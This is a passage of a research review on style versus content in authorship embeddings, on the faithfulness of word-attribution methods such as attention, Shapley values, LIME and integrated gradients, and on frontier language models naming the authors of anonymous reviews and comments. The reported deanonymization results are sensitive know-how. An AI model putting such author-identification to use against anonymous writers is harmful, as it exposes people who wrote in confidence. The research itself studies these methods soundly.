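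|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same forum | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The uncontrolled network had the best score on random pairs, 0.79, but scored only 0.58 when the two authors were in the same conversation. RoBERTa scored 0.53 on such pairs before it had any training in authorship. Most of what the uncontrolled network had learned was therefore useful only when different authors were discussing different things. The network trained on shared conversations scored about the same on every test.

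This control could also teach a network to penalize shared content. In the training data, the two texts came from the same conversation in every different-author pair, but in only 27% of same-author pairs. Shared content was therefore a sign of *different* authors, and a network could lower its loss by penalizing it. Wegmann and colleagues argue that such a network would have performed noticeably differently on random pairs, which share little content, than on pairs from one conversation. The scores of 0.71 and 0.69 show little difference between the two.

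Even posts from the same conversation can contain content clues about who wrote them. The researchers point out that if one post mentions "my husband" and another mentions "my wife", two different people probably wrote them.

### Setting style against content

An AUC measures how well a network recognizes authors, but not whether style or content has more influence on its embeddings. Wegmann and colleagues designed a test called STEL-or-Content to compare the two. Each item has an anchor sentence and two candidates, such as these invented ones:

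- Anchor: "gotta run, talk soon!!"
- Candidate 1: "I have to leave now. We will speak again soon."
- Candidate 2: "dunno where he put the keys"

Candidate 2 is the right answer, because it has the anchor's informal style. Candidate 1 has the same content in a formal style. The model's answer is whichever candidate has the embedding closer to the anchor's, so a correct answer means that style outweighed content. The 1,830 items cover four aspects of style: formality, simplicity, contractions such as "didn't", and digits in place of letters, as in "gr8". Guessing would score 0.5 on all of them. The table gives the scores of the networks trained on triplets:

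| Different-author texts in training | All items | Formality | Simplicity | Digits for letters | Contractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RoBERTa before training) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Same forum | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Same conversation | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Content control raised the overall score from 0.24 to 0.42, which is still below 0.5, so even the best network relied on content more often than on style. It did better than guessing only on formality, which affects a whole sentence. No network scored above 0.04 on contractions, which change very little of a sentence compared with a change of subject.

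Despite these low scores, the embeddings contained information about style both before and after fine-tuning, but content outweighed it in STEL-or-Content. In the simpler STEL test, the model matches two sentences to two anchors by style, and content doesn't help with either match. The fine-tuned networks scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on this test, and RoBERTa scored 0.80 before any of this training.

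To see what the best network had learned, the researchers sorted nearly 15,000 posts into seven groups by their embeddings. Two posts by the same author fell into the same group 46% of the time, compared with 20% for random groups of the same sizes. The groups they could interpret differed in small typing details. One contained posts with no final punctuation mark, another had many posts with a lower-case "i" for "I", and a third had curly apostrophes rather than the more common straight ones. These details are not topic words, but the shape of an apostrophe can depend on the device or its settings, so part of an author's apparent style may come from the device they use.

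### Synthetic paraphrases

Choosing posts from the same conversation controls only roughly for content. In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show an example from the Reddit training data in which the anchor and the second post by the same author both praise a Spider-Man game, while the other author's post is a complaint that there is no Android version. A network could get that example right from the content alone.

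Patel and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write the examples. They chose 40 features of style, such as active voice, long words and emojis, and for each one they collected 100 pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, one with the feature and one without it. An example for active voice might be:

- Anchor: "The committee rejected the plan."
- Same style, different content: "My sister painted the fence."
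- Different style, same content: "The plan was rejected by the committee."

In half of the examples, the third sentence paraphrases the anchor, as here, so a network that relied on content would get them wrong. In the other half, it paraphrases the second sentence, such as "The fence was painted by my sister." Both sentences then differ from the anchor in content, so content doesn't help the network tell which one belongs with it. The main StyleDistance model learned from an equal mixture of these examples and the Reddit ones.

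On a five-part version of STEL-or-Content, StyleDistance scored 0.29, the network trained on shared conversations 0.22, and plain RoBERTa 0.05. The 0.22 is lower than the 0.42 above because this average weights the five aspects equally, while nearly nine tenths of the items in the original test concern formality or simplicity. The clearest gain was on contractions, where the score rose from 0.02 to 0.20.

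Some of the improvement depends on training on the same features that are in the test. A version of the model trained only on synthetic examples scored 0.31. Removing the examples for the tested features lowered the score to 0.22, and also removing those for related features lowered it to 0.18. All of these scores are well below 0.5 but far above plain RoBERTa's, so some of what the model learned carried over to features it wasn't trained on.

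Sentiment is partly content, which is also a problem for this method. The 40 features include humour, sarcasm and positive sentiment, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they had to accept less exact paraphrases for features that blur style and content.

### A benchmark for style embeddings

These studies used different tests, so their models are hard to compare. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 models on 96 datasets in seven languages. The table shows results for seven of those models on four of the tests. Retrieval means finding more work by the same author, as in the LUAR experiments. In the verification tests, the model judges whether two passages have the same author, and guessing would score 50. Topic helps in the easy sets but not in the hard ones. The distractor test is an extended form of STEL-or-Content.

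| Model | Retrieval | Verification, easy | Verification, hard | Distractor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR, trained on authors without topic control | 77.6 | 86.6 | 61.2 | 10.6 |
| STAR, trained in the same way on more varied texts | 67.0 | 88.4 | 58.3 | 14.1 |
| CISR, trained on shared conversations | 45.9 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 32.3 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 75.5 | 62.2 | 44.2 |
| Jina v3, trained to represent meaning | 47.4 | 88.8 | 44.8 | 5.5 |
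| GPT-2 XL, a general language model | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.5 | 29.1 |
| Counts of 459 function words and phrases | 43.1 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 9.5 |

Models that keep topic information do better when authors tend to stick to particular topics, but models trained to discard it do better when topic doesn't help identify the author. CISR, the model by Wegmann and colleagues, beats LUAR by about 4 points on the hard sets but loses to it by 32 points on retrieval. Keeping topic information is probably the better choice for linking one person's accounts on a forum, but it could be a serious mistake when comparing a ransom note with suspects' emails.

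A good authorship verification score can mean little. Jina v3 was trained to capture the meaning of text, not to identify authors, yet on the easy sets it scored within a tenth of a point of the best of 40 models. On the hard sets it did worse than guessing.

The function-word counts, a modern version of Mosteller and Wallace's method, did poorly on nearly every test. Their 9.5 on the distractor test can be explained without assuming that function words encode topic. A paraphrase usually keeps many of the original's pronouns, articles and prepositions, so its counts are similar whatever the style. A single sentence also contains too few function words to reveal a habit, whereas Mosteller and Wallace worked with essays of about 2,000 words. The 52.3 on the hard verification sets casts more doubt on the method, although those passages are short too.

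A good distractor score also needs careful interpretation. GPT-2 XL scored nearly three times as high as LUAR on that test but barely beat chance at verification. A model whose embeddings represent content poorly is less easily misled by content. Wegmann and colleagues had warned against interpreting scores on their version of the test in isolation. StyleDistance's lead over CISR is also partly an artefact, because StyleDistance was trained on two of the eleven datasets in this test. Without them, the gap shrinks from 12 points to about 2.

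LUAR's score of 10.6 seems to contradict the paraphrasing experiment, in which it depended heavily on style. The amount of text probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues gave LUAR 16 comments or reviews at a time and argue that an author's style becomes visible only over a fairly long stretch of writing. The distractor test mostly compares short texts, in which the subject accounts for most of the words.

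### Can anyone separate style from content?

Some researchers now build the separation of style and content into the network. In *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, Man, Pham and colleagues (2026) use one encoder for style and another for content. Each encoder turns a document into a list of numbers, and a third component is trained to reconstruct the document from both lists. This component also predicts whether two style lists come from the same author and whether two content lists cover the same subject, and it generates written explanations for its predictions. To make the training difficult, the researchers pair texts by one author on different subjects, and texts by different authors on similar subjects.

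The researchers assume that style and content are independent, which they write as

*q*(*s*, *c* | *d*) = *q*(*s* | *d*) × *q*(*c* | *d*)

The equation requires only that, for a given document, the random variation the encoders add to *s* be unrelated to the variation they add to *c*. Both lists come from the same text, so both could contain its topic and still satisfy the equation. Any real separation between *s* and *c* has to come from the difficult pairs and the comparisons.

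The method does seem to help identify authors. On a benchmark drawn from five kinds of website, the right author was among the system's first eight candidates 72.2% of the time, compared with 58.3% with a single shared encoder and 66.0% without the comparison step. But these scores measure attribution, which can improve even if topic remains in the system's style list. The researchers report no test of the STEL-or-Content kind, which would check directly whether topic has been removed.

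Man and colleagues' explanation of an older model's results is also doubtful. CISR did very badly on the same benchmark, and they attribute this to content confusing it easily. In STEB, however, CISR was the best of all 40 models on the hard verification sets, where content doesn't help. It may instead have done badly because it no longer used topical clues that the other models still used, or because it is a small model trained on Reddit posts.

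Other researchers doubt that style and content can be completely separated. Wang and colleagues know of no way to remove all of a document's content while keeping its style, and they suspect that none exists. They add that content can be legitimate evidence of authorship, for example when someone on a forum discusses only a few subjects. Rivera Soto and colleagues also allow that style and content may overlap.

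The linguist Jack Grieve (2023), whose argument Wang summarizes, goes further and questions what function words measure. Grieve compared two columnists on the same newspaper. One tended to tell stories about past events and recurring people, while the other explained things in heavily modified noun phrases. Storytelling and explanation call for different pronouns and verb forms, and function words separated the two columnists in much the same way as a full grammatical analysis did. On this view, function words distinguish authors largely because authors write columns for slightly different purposes, rather than because each has a fixed pattern of word use. If that is right, removing every trace of a text's purpose would also remove much of what identifies its author.

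One way to examine this is to follow the same people from one setting to another. Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, did so for 40,000 authors of Reddit comments, books, emails and Wikipedia contributions. They represented each author as a mixture of styles:

*p*(*d* | author) = *π*₁*N*₁(*d*) + *π*₂*N*₂(*d*) + … + *π*ₖ*N*ₖ(*d*)

Here *d* is the embedding of a document, each *N* is a normal distribution of embeddings that represents one of the author's styles, and each *π* is the share of the author's writing in that style. For each author, the researchers chose the number of styles, from one to seven, that best predicted held-out documents. Of the fitted models, 21% had one style and 61% had two to four. Allowing several styles also made attribution more accurate.

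The clouds might represent topics, so that someone who posts about chess and cooking appears to have two styles. Yadav and colleagues reply that the improvement also appeared with embeddings designed to resist topic, including StyleDistance. That is some evidence, but StyleDistance still gets most of the distractor test wrong, so its embeddings could easily place the chess posts and the cooking posts in different clouds. Yadav and colleagues also tested Reddit communities kept out of the training data, which better addresses the concern because a cloud that stood for chess would be of little use in a forum about something else.

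## Whether word-level explanations reveal reliance on topic

Masking words or controlling topics usually means training a new model. To check an existing classifier, people often look instead at an explanation, a copy of the text in which an attribution method has highlighted the most important words. Suppose a classifier labels "We love baseball" joyful and the explanation highlights "baseball". The highlight would look the same whether the classifier treats the sport as a sign of joy or uses "baseball" only as context for "love", since people who love something name it. It would also look the same if the attribution method were wrong and the word hardly mattered.

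### Why readers cannot judge faithfulness by eye

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it faithfully describes what the model used. People need an explanation because they don't know how the model reached its answer, so they have nothing to check the explanation against. Correct labels don't help either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should show what led to the mistake.

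Even a useful explanation may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model worked. They consider plausible but unfaithful explanations especially dangerous in court, where a judge might rely on one to decide whether a defendant is likely to reoffend.

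Hayati and colleagues trained the classifier StyLEx on human highlights. They then trained a new BERT classifier on StyLEx's top words and took its success as evidence that StyLEx's explanations are relatively faithful. But that success shows only that the words predict the label. For example, "lovely" predicts joy whether or not StyLEx used it. A test of faithfulness would have to remove words from StyLEx's input and measure how its output changed.

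*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines word scores as faithful for a given kind of edit if they predict the effects of those edits to within a set tolerance and the model's training covered texts edited in that way. By this standard, gradient-based methods fail because they measure the effect of tiny changes to the numbers that represent a word, while people want to know the effect of removing the whole word. Methods that remove words fail because the model may never have trained on texts with gaps. The definition also implies that scores that correctly predict the effect of deleting "baseball" may not predict the effect of replacing it with "chess".

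Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful for every model and text, since any explanation simplifies. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or groups of texts.

### One word, several scores

Even a perfectly calculated score can be hard to interpret. Take a toy classifier that reads only two words and gives these probabilities of joy:

| Words in the text | Probability of joy |
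|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "baseball" | 0 |
| "love" | 0.3 |
| "love" and "baseball" | 0.9 |

Word deletion, also called leave-one-out, removes one word from the full text and records how far the output falls. Without "baseball" the output falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so "baseball" scores 0.6. Without "love" it falls to 0, so "love" scores 0.9. The scores add up to 1.5, more than the full output of 0.9, because each score includes the joint effect of the two words. Adding each word separately to an empty text leaves out the joint effect, so "baseball" scores 0 and "love" scores 0.3.

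Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. If *v* is the classifier's output and *S* the set of words already present, the value of a word *w* is

*φ*(*w*) = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *w*) − *v*(*S*)]

"Baseball" adds nothing when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes after "love", so its Shapley value is 0.3. "Love" adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.9 when it comes second, so its value is 0.6. The two values add up to the full output of 0.9. A text of 20 words has about a million combinations of present and absent words, so software usually tests only a sample of them.

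LIME fits a simple formula to the classifier's behaviour around one text. It hides random sets of words, records the output each time, and finds the numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit

output ≈ *c* + *a* × love + *b* × baseball

Here each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if hidden. The scores are *a* and *b*. LIME gives more weight to versions closer to the original text, and the choice of weights affects the result. If all four versions count equally, "baseball" scores 0.3. If the full text has a weight of 1, each one-word version ½ and the empty version ¼, "baseball" scores 0.4.

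| Method | "love" | "baseball" |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the word to an empty text | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| LIME, more weight on fuller versions | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Deletion from the full text | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Every row is correct. The scores differ because the effect of "baseball" depends on whether "love" is also in the text, and a single score per word cannot show this. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such explanations assume each part of the text contributes independently.

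Choosing the best row doesn't solve the problem. Suppose another classifier adds 0.3 for "baseball" and 0.6 for "love", giving 0.9 for both. It has the same Shapley values as the toy classifier, but it would raise the probability of joy for every text about baseball, including sad ones. The toy classifier would do so only for texts that also contained "love". Deletion distinguishes the two, because the score for "baseball" is 0.3 in the adding classifier and 0.6 in the toy classifier. But the deletion score alone can't show whether a classifier raises the probability of joy for every text about baseball. A classifier that adds 0.6 for "baseball" and 0.3 for "love" would do this, and its deletion score for "baseball" is also 0.6.

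None of the scores shows whether the topic of baseball matters. If the toy classifier still outputs 0.9 when "chess" replaces "baseball", it only needs "love" to have an object. If it outputs 0.3, it relies on baseball in particular. "Baseball" has a deletion score of 0.6 in both cases.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seem to avoid the need for a separate attribution method, because the model computes them itself. In the simplest design, the network turns each word *t* into a list of numbers *h*ₜ, gives it a weight *α*ₜ, and bases its answer on the weighted average:

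output = *σ*(*θ* · Σₜ *α*ₜ*h*ₜ)

The weights add up to 1, *θ* is a list of numbers set during training, and *σ* turns the result into a probability. Researchers often displayed the weights as highlights.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether such highlights can be trusted, mainly with Bi-LSTM networks. They ranked words by attention, by gradients and by the effect of deleting each word, then compared the rankings using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average *τ* of 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, the average *τ* between attention and gradients was about 0.65. Gradients and deletion generally agreed more with each other than with attention.

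The researchers also searched for different weights that left the output almost unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. This can happen because a Bi-LSTM mixes information between words before it applies attention, so the numbers at "was" may already include information from "waste". If *θ* · *h*ₜ is about −4.6 at both words, the output is 0.01 however the weight is divided between them.

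Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights separately for each review, without showing that any trained network would compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new networks to match the original network's outputs while making their attention weights as different from its weights as possible. This partly worked. On IMDb, one new network was as accurate as the original, and its weights differed from the original's by 0.41 out of a possible 0.69.

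They then used weights from both kinds of network to guide a simpler classifier that could not see a word's neighbours:

| Weights given to the simpler classifier | F1, IMDb reviews | F1, film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 86.3 | 81.2 |
| From the original network | 90.5 | 82.4 |
| From a network trained to differ | 70.0 | 59.2 |

The original weights therefore contain some information about which words matter, and the alternative ones are worse than no guidance. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide one of several possible explanations. They also found that some networks barely need attention. In a task that separated hockey posts from baseball posts, giving every word equal weight lowered F1 only from 94.2 to 93.4. When attention makes so little difference, highlights based on it can't explain much.

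The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations, and both papers show that a model can make the same predictions with different attention weights. If attention falls on "baseball", the network took information from that position, but that information may have come from another word, such as "love". *Order in the Court* (2021) lists attempts to make attention more faithful, including training it to select fewer words and accounting for the size of the numbers that represent each word.

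### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Other methods can disagree about how much a topic word matters. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which BERT classified a sentence from a film review. One method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two others gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that BERT judged films by the people in them could find support for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

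To learn which methods to believe, the researchers created classifiers whose shortcuts they knew. They copied some texts from a dataset, inserted invented words at random positions, and let those words alone determine the new labels. Then they added the altered copies to the original data, which made it 20% larger. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- One invented word determines the label.
- An invented word determines the label only if another invented word is also present.
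- Two invented words are present, and their order determines the label.

The combinations imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means little by itself.

BERT and LSTM classifiers trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time on new texts with planted shortcuts, while classifiers trained only on the original data were right half the time. The planted words must therefore have determined the answers. A good method should put them at the top of its ranking. The table shows how often the planted words took the top place, or how much of the top two they filled, in short film-review sentences:

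| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Gradient, average | 41% | 44% | 42% | 28% | 23% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 58% | 31% | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 29% | 58% | 31% | 100% | 72% | 83% |
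| Integrated gradients from a placeholder word | 71% | 58% | 71% | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 98% | 88% | 77% | 100% | 84% | 85% |

One of the simplest methods worked best for BERT. It scores each word by the length (L2 norm) of its gradient, a vector with one number for each number that represents the word. A gradient of (3, −3) has a length of about 4.2 but an average of 0, so averaging can hide a word that matters a great deal. Because a length is never negative, it doesn't show whether a word pushed the answer towards joy or away from it.

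Hayati and colleagues found, using integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, that "baseball" was important to BERT. With that baseline, in 71% of these short sentences, the top-ranked word was not the single word that determined the answer. On the much longer IMDb reviews, a reader would have had to go through an average of 105 words down the ranking to reach it. Using more steps between the baseline and the real text made no difference.

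That makes the high score for "baseball" weak evidence, though the score may still be right. The planted words were new to BERT and completely determined the label, whereas a real topic word usually shifts a probability that also depends on other words. Bastings and colleagues tested only BERT and LSTM models and trained each classifier once. Gradient length missed about half of the planted words in the LSTM's combinations, so their results support checking a method on the model in question rather than using gradient length everywhere.

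A word-level explanation can also identify the right words without revealing the rule that uses them. On the ordered pair, an explanation with a perfect score would highlight both words but would not show that their order mattered.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In Bastings and colleagues' tests, every text contained a shortcut, and the researchers knew which words to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a user doesn't know what to look for. They worked with images, so their results are only suggestive for text. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, assess X-rays of knees and recognize dog breeds. In some versions, one label always came with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

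A network counted as relying on a shortcut if adding the cue to new images changed its answer to the associated label more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

When an image contained the tag, the highlights usually included it, but they often did so for normal networks too. The researchers compared each set of highlights with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For dog breeds, integrated gradients scored 0.79 on networks that relied on the tag and 0.77 on networks that didn't, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that a network relied on it. For hand X-rays, the difference was larger, 0.67 against 0.46.

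Images without the tag posed the opposite problem, because no method can highlight a tag that isn't there. Likewise, someone who looked only at explanations of joyful texts about food would never see "baseball" highlighted. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of three types of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, only one type brought the median down to 2. With that type, the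 user names a concept, such as stripes, and the method measures how much the output depends on it, so it tests something the user already suspects.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which is more optimistic, proposes a common way to score how well different types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective. An odd word in a text is also easier to notice than blur in a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, noticed "charles" in their question classifier. A topic spread over hundreds of words is harder to notice, as blur is, because no single word need stand out.

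### Sentiment stored at commas and nouns

Another difficulty concerns where a model keeps information after reading it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models that read from left to right and predict the next word. At every word or punctuation mark, such a model has a list of numbers *h*, which changes from layer to layer. The researchers found a direction *d* in these numbers that separates positive from negative text. The size of *h* · *d* measures sentiment at that position, and they could remove it with

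*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

where *d* has length 1. The direction also responds to context. In GPT-2, words such as "fail" in "You never fail" started out negative and became positive after a few layers.

The researchers applied this to film-review sentences that contained a comma and that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every position lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half as large a loss. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. The model had therefore stored some sentiment information at the commas, which express no sentiment themselves.

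The same thing happened with short stories about people who love or hate parties. The researchers replaced the information the model had stored for a phrase such as "John loves parties," with information from "John hates parties." Replacing it only at the words weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and replacing it only at the commas weakened it by 37%. Storage at punctuation mattered more over longer distances. When 22 irrelevant words and word pieces followed each phrase, replacing the information at the full stop had a 15% larger effect than replacing it at the phrase itself.

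Models can also store sentiment at a topic word. When GPT-2 completed texts of the form "I thought this movie was great, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is", parts of the network copied sentiment from "great" and "loved" to the last "movie", and later parts read it from there. Attention to "movie" could therefore look like reliance on the topic when the network was retrieving the reviewer's opinion.

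Explanations based on internal positions are the most vulnerable to this problem. If an explanation scores the numbers inside a later layer, it may credit a comma or "movie" with the effect of "great". Deleting "great" from the original text would still show its effect, wherever the model stores the result. But deleting "movie" might change the output just because it removes a place for storing sentiment. Tigges and colleagues didn't test this or study BERT, so it is only a possible reason why "movies" scores high in Hummingbird.

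Storage can't explain every strange highlight. Brandl and Eberle found high scores for the marker at the start of a text, but a model that reads from left to right can't store a review's sentiment there, because the marker comes before the review.

A single direction also leaves out much of what a model represents. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) controlled the topic by having GPT-4o write about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time. It described each event positively and negatively, in four tones and for four kinds of reader, which produced 3,536 texts. For each pair of positive and negative texts, the researchers measured the difference between a model's internal numbers for the two texts.

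In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference pointed in nearly the same direction for every tone and audience. But that shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference. Part of the rest depended on tone and audience. When Du and colleagues added the part linked to a particular tone while Llama generated text, judges chose the result as the better example of that tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the texts kept the intended sentiment. Studies that remove only the shared direction may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on sentiment. A highlight that gives each word one combined score also can't separate sentiment from tone.

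### Tests on larger language models

Recent tests on larger models have found modest agreement between attribution scores and the effects of interventions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP (a widely used way to estimate Shapley values) and integrated gradients on 116 internal features of a language model instead of on words. The researchers strengthened or weakened each feature and compared the effect with the feature's score. For a linear classifier built on the features, both methods' scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effect and at −0.05 with its direction, which is no better than chance. The classifier's own weights did better on direction, at 0.41.

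If word scores behave similarly, a high score for "baseball" would be some evidence that the word matters, but almost no evidence that it makes a text seem more joyful. However, internal features may be harder to attribute correctly than words.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer create another complication, because a word in the prompt can affect the answer indirectly, through the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces a method that traces this influence through the generated text. The researchers tested it on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by altering the input words that it ranked as important. On two sets of questions, it predicted the effects of these changes better than the usual approach in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11%. The improvement shows that the usual approach misses some indirect influence,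 but not that the new rankings are faithful enough to rule out reliance on topic. The tests also used factual and mathematical questions, not judgments of style.

### From a highlight to a test

Highlights can suggest which topic words to investigate, but only a change to the text or the topic can show whether the classifier relies on them. The evidence supports a procedure like this one:

1. **Check the attribution method.** Plant a known shortcut in a copy of the training data, train the same type of classifier on it, and see which method finds the planted words. Include a shortcut that depends on two words, because a method that finds single words may miss combinations.
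2. **Collect highlights from many texts.** Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing inputs that contain the suspected cue and explaining the label it is supposed to favour. To investigate sport and joy, a researcher would therefore need texts about sport and scores for joy. Texts on other subjects may reveal cues that nobody suspected.
3. **State a hypothesis that could be wrong**, such as "mentioning baseball raises the probability of joy even when the tone stays the same".
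4. **Change the topic and the tone separately.** Record probabilities as well as labels.
5. **Test the classifier on new texts** in which the topic doesn't predict the style.

For the fourth step, the researcher could write four versions of one sentence. These are invented probabilities of joy for two classifiers:

| Sentence | Relies on baseball whatever the tone | Relies on baseball only with a happy tone |
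|---|---|---|
| We had a lovely afternoon at the baseball | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| We had a lovely afternoon at the chess | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| We had a dreadful afternoon at the baseball | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| We had a dreadful afternoon at the chess | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Swapping one word in the happy sentence would give the same result for both classifiers. The unhappy sentences distinguish them, because one classifier also predicts joy for a bad day at the baseball. The test should include several replacements, such as "opera" and "gardening", in case "chess" has associations of its own. It should also include harmless edits, such as "morning" for "afternoon", because some classifiers react to almost any change. If those edits move the probability by 0.25 on average, a change of 0.30 for "baseball" is weak evidence that the classifier relies on topic.

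Swapping words can still miss a classifier's reliance on a topic that many words express together, as the masking experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest. Testing the classifier on new texts about the topic works better. For example, a researcher could give a joy classifier ordinary match reports, even if the explanations had never highlighted "baseball". Wiegand and colleagues ran a similar test when they gave their abuse classifier mostly harmless tweets about football.

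## What frontier models cite when they judge style

The classifiers described so far learned from labelled examples, which researchers could check for links between topic and label. Many people now ask a large language model to judge a text instead of training a classifier. They can't inspect the data that shaped the model's answer, but they can ask the model to list its evidence.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected many lists of the observations models cite when they identify an author. They gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples. Each model had to number its observations, support each one with a quotation and a reason, and rate its strength. It also had to name the deciding factor, the author and its confidence.

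Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published these reviews or their authors' names, so the model could not have memorized the answers. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

The model's explanations usually combined style and content. For a new story by Joyce Carol Oates, it cited fragmentary sentences and menacing speech without quotation marks, and treated "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter" as decisive. For a signed review in a sustainability journal, it cited the reviewer's remark about being a wellbeing researcher and a specialist point about economic growth. Those two details left only a few candidates, and British spelling and phrasing ruled out most of them.

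### How far topic goes on its own

A model could name a paper's author just by recalling who works on the subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 new papers on language technology that Pangram 4.1, a program for detecting AI-written text, had labelled human. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name one early-career and one senior researcher who work on the problem. In a separate prompt, they gave it the full text and asked for the most likely junior and senior author. Naming any co-author counted as correct.

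| What the model read | What the prompt asked | Senior name correct | At least one name correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this? | 9% | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 41% | 53% |
| Full text | Who wrote this? | 65% | 76% |

The last column corresponds to 4, 18 and 26 of the 34 papers. Topic is therefore quite often enough to identify an author, and the full text adds some information.

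The full text also contains much more content, such as methods, datasets and examples, so the extra 23 points do not measure style. The researchers removed names, bibliographies, acknowledgements and links but kept citations in the body of the paper. In a larger set of 120 papers, Opus 5.5 named an author for 61% of the 18 papers that cited their authors' own work and for 30% of the rest.

The prompts also asked different questions. The one with the abstract asked who works on the problem, and many of those people did not write the paper, so Opus 5.5 might have identified more authors if the prompt had asked who wrote it. But an abstract is a sample of the authors' prose, so some of the 53% may come from style. A cleaner experiment would ask who wrote the paper every time and compare the full text with a detailed summary in someone else's words.

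For journal reviews, the subject reveals much less about who the writer is. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer for 2.0% of 789 public reviews from the reviewed paper's title and abstract alone, and for 28.4% from the review. But a review has its own content, including opinions, favourite references and hints about the reviewer's field. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. Few reviews contained such citations, so about three quarters of its correct answers came from reviews without them.

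### Changing the wording but keeping the content

Paraphrasing tests the role of wording more directly. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to disguise the author's style and preserve the content. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors. The table averages the results for the two rewrites:

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
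|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Public reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |

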